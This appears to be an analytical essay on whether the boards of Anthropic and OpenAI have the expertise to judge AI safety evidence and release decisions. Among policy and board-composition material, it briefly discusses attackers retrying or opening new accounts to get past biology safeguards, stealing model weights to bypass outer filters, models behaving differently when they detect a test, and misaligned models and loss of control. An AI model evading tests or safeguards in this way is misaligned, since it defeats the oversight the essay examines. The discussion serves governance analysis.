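The technical answer is itself a judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that the previous version of the model, released in September, could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also reported, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed but noted that the finding may depend on fewer than ten experts, with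 only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

The results for the November version are no easier to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that 27 of 32 participants in two test scenarios thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but asked what score would have, a question any director could also ask.

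Suppose the board accepts the finding and turns to the safeguards. In August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the model was blocking too many harmless ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The table applies a cut of that size to an invented case with ten million biology requests a month, 100 of them dangerous.

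| Setting | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests let through | Chance that an attacker gets through within 20 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: blocks 5% of harmless and 99% of dangerous requests | 500,000 | 1 | 18% |
| Looser: blocks 0.75% of harmless and 95% of dangerous requests | 75,000 | 5 | 64% |

The commercial director would notice that 425,000 more customer requests went through. The safety researcher would worry about the last column, which assumes each try is independent. The cybersecurity executive might point out that the company could close an account after three blocked requests. An attacker with one account would then have about a 14% chance of success under the looser setting, less than the 18% under the strict setting without that rule. If attackers can easily open new accounts, most of this benefit disappears. So the directors can't choose a setting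 by collecting one answer from each specialist, because each specialist's answer depends on the others'.

The restricted form raises similar problems. If each vetted organisation has a one in 1,000 chance per year of misusing Mythos or letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 18% with 200 organisations and 86% with 2,000. How many to admit is therefore a security decision as well as a commercial one. Anthropic also used the September version's abilities in Claude Security, a product for all its enterprise customers. A director would need to know whether customers could use that product to do things Fable would refuse. Because Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, a thief who copied its weights could try to run it without Fable's outer safeguards.

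Governments can also disrupt the commercial plan. Techzine's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Washington sent it a directive to block access, then made them available again. An investor who had forecast revenue without asking the lawyer about this possibility would have been wrong.

### Work that divides well

Other work is much easier to hand to specialists. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that developers should have a team that is independent of senior management, checks whether risk management works, and reports directly to the board. If the team finds that staff skipped two required tests, every director can understand the problem without knowing how to run the tests. Schuett accepts that management can capture an audit team and that the team's value depends on its members' ability to spot bad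 practices. The board's audit committee can watch for capture and for weak auditors on behalf of the other directors.

Anthropic's policy contains a similar check. About once a year, an outsider reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good. This limit is sensible because checking procedures takes much less technical knowledge than judging decisions.

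Knowledge of financing is also easy to divide. A former finance director can compare two loans and recommend the cheaper one, and the rest of the board can rely on the figures once an auditor has checked them. But the full board should discuss any loan that the company can repay only if it releases its next model on time, because such a loan could put pressure on a later safety decision.

In legal compliance, the lawyer can tell the others whether an incident meets the legal definition and when the company must report it. The lawyer may need the safety researcher to explain what the model did, but the two of them can settle the matter and give the board a short answer.

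In all three cases, specialists work to a fairly settled standard, and someone else can usually check the result.

### Weighing test results against competitors

A simple formula shows why the decision to release a model is harder to divide. Suppose the release has a benefit B, and a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. On expected value alone, the release is worthwhile if B > pL. If B is 10 and L is 1,000, p has to be below 1%. The investor could estimate B, the diplomat L and the safety researcher p, without needing to understand each other's fields.

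But the researcher may only be able to say that p is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. The decision then depends on how cautious to be within that range. That isn't a technical question, but commercial or political judgement isn't enough to answer it, because a director can't choose sensibly without some idea of why the range is so wide.

Directors may get only words, without even a range. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses words to grade the claims in its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It rates unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive as "very unlikely", and the company as "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. A director who takes these words to mean 1% and 70% would put the risk at 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%. One who takes them to mean 5% and 55% would get 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25%. Under the 1% limit above,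 the first would vote for the release and the second against it, although both had read the same summary. Defining the words would help if directors read the definitions.

Competition makes this worse. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, an attacker needs only one of them, and the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if at least one is available. Each developer can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would leave the risk at 5%, even though the five are jointly responsible for that risk.

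To assess that argument, directors need to know whether the rivals' models are as dangerous, whether the rivals will keep selling them, and whether a government could restrain all five. These are technical, commercial and policy questions, and a wrong answer to any of them could reverse the conclusion. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve this kind of argument. The release decision most likely to need a vote from Anthropic's directors is therefore one of the hardest to divide among specialists.

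### Briefing the others

The best argument for relying on briefings is that more technical knowledge among the other directors would often make no difference. The outside reviewers of the September version and Mowshowitz on the November version both agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about new biological and chemical weapons, though they criticised how Anthropic had reached it. A diplomat who heard that from the safety researcher would have good reason to accept the conclusion. The reviewers complained that too few experts had graded the model and that no third party had checked the result. The diplomat could ask for more experts and an outside check without learning biology.

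Anthropic divides technical review in this way. Its policy allows outside reviewers to read different parts of a Risk Report according to their expertise, as long as at least one of them sees each part. The drawback is that no reviewer has to weigh the report as a whole. This is acceptable for advisers, but anyone who votes on the report has to weigh it as a whole.

Briefing works less well when specialists disagree. Anthropic judged that its November model had not crossed the company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

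One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is to double the pace of progress in AI's overall abilities. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double that pace. The July version also excludes cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. A director who had only a short briefing might miss these points and conclude that the model was just under the limit. Someone who understood them might still side with Mowshowitz, but would know what the dispute was about.

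Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and the public version omits important information. It has also promised to delay development if necessary when it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. As the evidence becomes more subjective, the person who summarises it for the board has more influence over the vote.

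The strongest argument for requiring every voter to understand the technical evidence is that summarising it can involve deciding how cautious the company should be. A safety researcher who turns a range of 0.1% to 5% into "low risk" has in effect made that decision for the other directors. They may not notice, particularly if they are given the cost of a delay as a precise sum of money, which they are likely to weigh too heavily.

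Like the arguments from votes and duties, this argument supports only a low minimum standard for each director. Directors need to know what the tests measured, how uncertain the result is and where the specialists disagree. A board could also have two specialists brief it separately, at least one of whom had no part in building or testing the model. Each director could then write down their own estimate of the risk before anyone presented the cost of a delay. If the estimates ranged from 0.3% to 2.25%, the directors would know that they had understood the briefings differently.

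### What AI law requires of directors

AI law does not require even this much. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to a rule about boards. Its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, which can go to a committee of the supervising directors or another suitable independent body. The board must also check whether the people managing those risks have enough resources. But the code sets no competence test for the committee's members.

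California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance. They must also let employees report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law sets no competence test for those directors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Neither law appears to set a competence test for directors.

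A developer could therefore comply with these rules even if nobody on its safety committee could explain a model test. European bank regulators, by contrast, expect every director to understand the main risks. Illinois's audits should give boards better information, but directors who can't understand a safety report may not understand an audit of it either.

Anthropic's policy has the same gap. It requires outside reviewers to have significant expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, and stresses that they should know how such tests can mislead. But it sets no such standard for the directors who may have to approve the same report. The company could start by applying the reviewers' standard to two or three of its non-executive directors.

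## How OpenAI and Anthropic have composed their boards

OpenAI has put two AI safety researchers on the board committee that reviews its releases. Anthropic's non-executive directors have mostly run or financed companies in other fields. When either company announces an appointment, it explains what the new director adds but mentions no minimum standard that every director must meet. This is consistent with judging the suitability of the board as a whole.

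### Twelve safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025 and found board-level risk committees at only three. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20%, while a company that copied the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than in the other three areas they examined. One explanation they offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

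Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, so they could have missed a committee that a framework didn't mention. They also couldn't tell whether a committee did its job well.

Anthropic has since told investors, in its October share-offering document, that its board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of its models (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). This doesn't necessarily raise the count from three to four, because the earlier comparison covered a different kind of document. OpenAI's committee is older, and the main change has been to its membership.

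### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, shortly after its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike left. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could at first only make recommendations and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Altman left the committee that September.

The SSC is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee reviews models and can require fixes or a delay before a release, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also promised that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations.

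The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. His research includes automated ways to evaluate how robust AI models are. OpenAI (2024) appointed him to its board to add expertise in AI safety and alignment, the study of how to make models pursue the goals people intend. He sits on the Foundation's board but has no vote on the company's. He may attend all the company board's meetings and see its information about safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025). Those rights come from OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Kolter is the only person besides Bonta named in the agreement, and the arrangement at that point relied heavily on his expertise.

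A second, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and then evaluated frontier models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the non-profit. But Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he was joining the non-profit's board and serving on the SSC. The two accounts probably differ because he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

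Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he thinks a rapid acceleration in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and believes OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and describes these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He adds that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

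A company that recruits an expert on catastrophic risk will often get someone with strong opinions about it. The Foundation seems to have wanted this, since in its announcement it praised people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

Christiano's appointment gave OpenAI a second specialist, but it also took much of his help away from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. He remains a senior adviser there, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His earlier job at OpenAI is a smaller problem, because it ended about five years before he joined the board, and British guidance stops treating past employment as a likely threat to independence at roughly that point.

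### Nine directors and who can vote

Inside Philanthropy profiled eight Foundation directors in June. Christiano is the ninth, assuming nobody else has joined or left since. The last column of the table matters because seven of the nine also vote on the company's board.

| Director | Background | Main kinds of knowledge | Votes on the company's board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zico Kolter (SSC chair) | Machine learning professor who studies AI safety | Technical | No |
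| Paul Christiano (SSC) | Alignment researcher and government adviser | Technical, policy | No |
| Adam D'Angelo (SSC) | Chief executive of Quora, former technology chief of Facebook | Commercial, technical (software) | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone (SSC) | Retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | Security, policy | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Litigator and former general counsel of Sony | Policy (law) | Yes |
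| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce, now runs an AI start-up | Commercial, technical (software) | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Cancer doctor who developed drugs and ran the Gates Foundation | Policy (health), commercial | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of an infrastructure investment firm | Commercial | Yes |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Commercial, technical | Yes |

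In November 2025 the SSC had four members. Seligman was on the original committee and was probably still the fourth member. If so, Christiano's arrival brings the total to five. The two AI safety specialists would then need one more vote for a majority, which could come from a former technology chief, a former head of Cyber Command or a lawyer who dealt with the hacking of Sony Pictures. They would be in a much better position than the lone researcher on the example board of nine.

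The earlier voting model, which uses invented accuracy figures, gives a rough estimate of how much the second specialist helps. A committee of one expert and four literate members decides correctly about 75% of the time, compared with about 82% for two experts and three literate members. The model does not account for the chance that Kolter could persuade the others without a second specialist.

The voting directors on the company's board include people who have run software companies but nobody known for testing whether AI models are dangerous. Kolter and Christiano can speak at board meetings if these directors let them, but they can't vote on how much computing power to buy or how fast to expand. Such decisions can determine how much pressure there already is to release a model by the time anyone asks the SSC about it.

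One advantage of keeping the specialists off the company's board is that they don't have to weigh safety against its shareholders' interests. They also have two of the nine votes on the Foundation's board, which appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But replacing directors is a drastic way to settle a disagreement. When an earlier OpenAI board fired Altman in November 2023, he was back within four days and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). D'Angelo is the only one of the directors who fired him who still has a seat.

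### Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share-offering document it filed on 26 October, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes that elect the rest. Stokel-Walker described the same division of power on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading.

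The table shows Anthropic's board as reconstructed on 7 October in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), before the offering changed who votes for the directors outside the trust's control.

| Director | Elected by | Background | Main kinds of knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Ordinary shareholders | Chief executive, co-founder and AI researcher | Technical, commercial |
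| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Ordinary shareholders | President and co-founder | Commercial |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders | Technology investor | Commercial |
| Reed Hastings | The LTBT | Co-founder of Netflix | Commercial |
| Chris Liddell | The LTBT | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and former deputy White House chief of staff | Commercial, policy |
| Vas Narasimhan | The LTBT | Doctor, scientist and chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Commercial, policy (regulation) |
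| Vacant | The LTBT | | |

The vacancy dates from May, when Jay Kreps, a software engineer who co-founded the data company Confluent, resigned. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His departure temporarily ended the majority held by the trust's appointees, leaving them with three of the six occupied seats, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie. The board also lost the non-executive who had most recently worked as an engineer.

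Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Both committee members bring useful experience. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. He has probably seen many trials that were too small to detect a danger, and should recognise the same fault in a test of whether a model helps amateurs in a laboratory. But AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a product, without the regulatory approval a drug company needs before it sells anything.

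Sharma suggests that before a launch the board should have the finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and pay. Liddell, a former finance chief of two of the world's largest companies, could easily spot a calculation that made the delay look less affordable than it was.

Neither of them has built or tested AI models for a living. They can ask Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers for help, but they will find it hard to judge between specialists who disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A committee of two is also fragile, because one resignation would leave a single member.

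The stated reasons for these appointments are broad. Daniela Amodei praised Liddell's record in technology, public service and governance, and Anthropic quotes her as saying that the company looks for this kind of judgement and experience on its board. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, describes its task as finding directors who will balance the company's commitments to shareholders and to the public. Neither statement lists the fields the board must cover.

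Anthropic is also using an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating committee. The trust still elects most of the board, so this gives management a say in recruiting directors but not control. Her seat would matter most if the trustees relied on the committee to judge which candidates understood AI.

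### The trustees

The trust itself was meant to include people with that knowledge. When Anthropic introduced the LTBT, it described five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise (businesses or charities run for a social purpose). The October filing lists the same four fields as the intended expertise. This is a test of the trustees as a group, though nobody is required to enforce it.

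| Trustee | Background | Main kinds of knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Policy (global health) |
| Richard Fontaine | Runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Policy (national security) |
| Ben Bernanke, since July 2026 | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Policy (economics) |
| Chris Stubbs, since October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology | Technical (outside AI), policy |
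| Vacant since August 2026 | | |

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, held the fifth seat until he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026). Trustees may not hold equity in the company, but a possible job there is also a financial interest, and it is harder to rule out. Cuéllar had co-led a California working group on frontier AI models, so the trust also lost a member who knew AI policy well.

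Of the four intended fields, only AI safety is missing from the table. The trust initially had that expertise in Christiano, one of the original five trustees, who left for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

A week after Stubbs's appointment, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust continued to look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This fairly describes the trustees' published careers, but leaves open how much safety expertise such a body needs.

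Anthropic argues that AI's effects reach well beyond the technology. When Bernanke was appointed, Anthropic said the trust chooses members for expertise across a wide range of areas, and Daniela Amodei said AI might have larger economic effects than any other technology in modern history. When Cuéllar joined, Shah told Anthropic that the trust needed people who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. Amodei's reason for welcoming Stubbs was closer to the skill needed to assess a safety report. She praised him for following the evidence against the prevailing view in his field when he helped show that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

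This is more convincing for some of the trustees' tasks than for others. Their main power is to elect directors, and someone who has led a central bank or a large charity has plenty of practice at judging people. The trustees could ask an outside specialist to interview candidates for a technical seat. A wide range of experience also helps with advice on jobs, wars or public health.

The trustees' experience helps much less when Anthropic's safety policy requires the trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. To assess the report well, they have to judge how dangerous several companies' models are. Stubbs and Bernanke have long experience of drawing conclusions from messy data and could probably learn quickly how to read the report. But if two specialists disagreed about a model's hidden ability, no trustee would have the background to judge who was right.

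The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, so a gap in their knowledge can persist. Outside shareholders can do little about it. Sharma notes that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year before suing to enforce the trust agreement, and very few could afford such a stake in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

Mowshowitz also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. So for now, the trust's lack of a safety specialist may matter less than the founders' own views. It would matter much more once the founders left, because fewer of the people in charge would have built the models themselves.

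### Applying the tests

The next table applies the tests to non-executive directors only. It treats the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's voting directors separately. An expert is someone whose published career is in the field, which for technical knowledge means building or testing AI models.

| Test | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI's company board, voting directors | Anthropic's board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
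| Individual bar: every director can explain a safety report and how it might mislead | Biographies can't show | Biographies can't show | Biographies can't show |
| Collective test: one expert in each field | Passes | Passes except on technical knowledge | Passes on policy and commercial knowledge only |
| Collective test: two experts in each field | Passes except, probably, on security | Fails on technical and, probably, security knowledge | Passes on commercial and perhaps policy knowledge |
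| Combined rule: the individual bar and one expert in each field | Depends on the individual bar | Fails on the collective half | Fails on the collective half |

The results depend heavily on which directors count. Anthropic's board would have a technical expert if Dario Amodei counted, and neither of OpenAI's specialists would count if the test covered only directors who vote on the company's business.

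Both companies' boards have less expertise in security than in any other area. Nakasone has one of the strongest security backgrounds in the world, but if he left, the OpenAI Foundation's board would have nobody who had made a career of protecting computer systems. Kolter studies how people can make models misbehave, which is a different subject from stopping spies from copying the weights. At Anthropic, Liddell may well have dealt with security when he worked in the White House, but his biography doesn't show it.

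The first row is blank for everyone, and reading the biographies more carefully wouldn't fill it. Hastings has a master's degree in computer science from the 1980s, but that is little indication of what he knows about today's models. Desmond-Hellmann developed cancer drugs, so she probably understands trials at least as well as most AI researchers, but she may or may not know that a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Any of these directors could have spent the past year learning from the company's staff, and a director with an impressive technical biography might not have read a safety report closely for months.

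Biographies also don't show how directors behave in meetings. Kolter's committee has delayed releases, which is better evidence of oversight than a director's title, though the public doesn't know whether the delays were long enough or whether other releases should have been delayed too. No similar record is public for Anthropic's committee. Its members may ask excellent questions, but Anthropic's board usually doesn't have to vote on a release.

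For the same reason, readers can't use the table to rank the two companies. A board that decides on releases needs more expertise than one that mostly reviews management's decisions, and Anthropic may have composed its board mainly to review. But its directors must still vote on changes to the safety policy and on the hardest Risk Reports. If Kreps's former seat is still empty, the trust could give it to someone who has designed safety tests and add that person to the safety and risk committee. That appointment would put a technical expert among Anthropic's non-executives, although the board would still need someone who knows how to protect the model weights.
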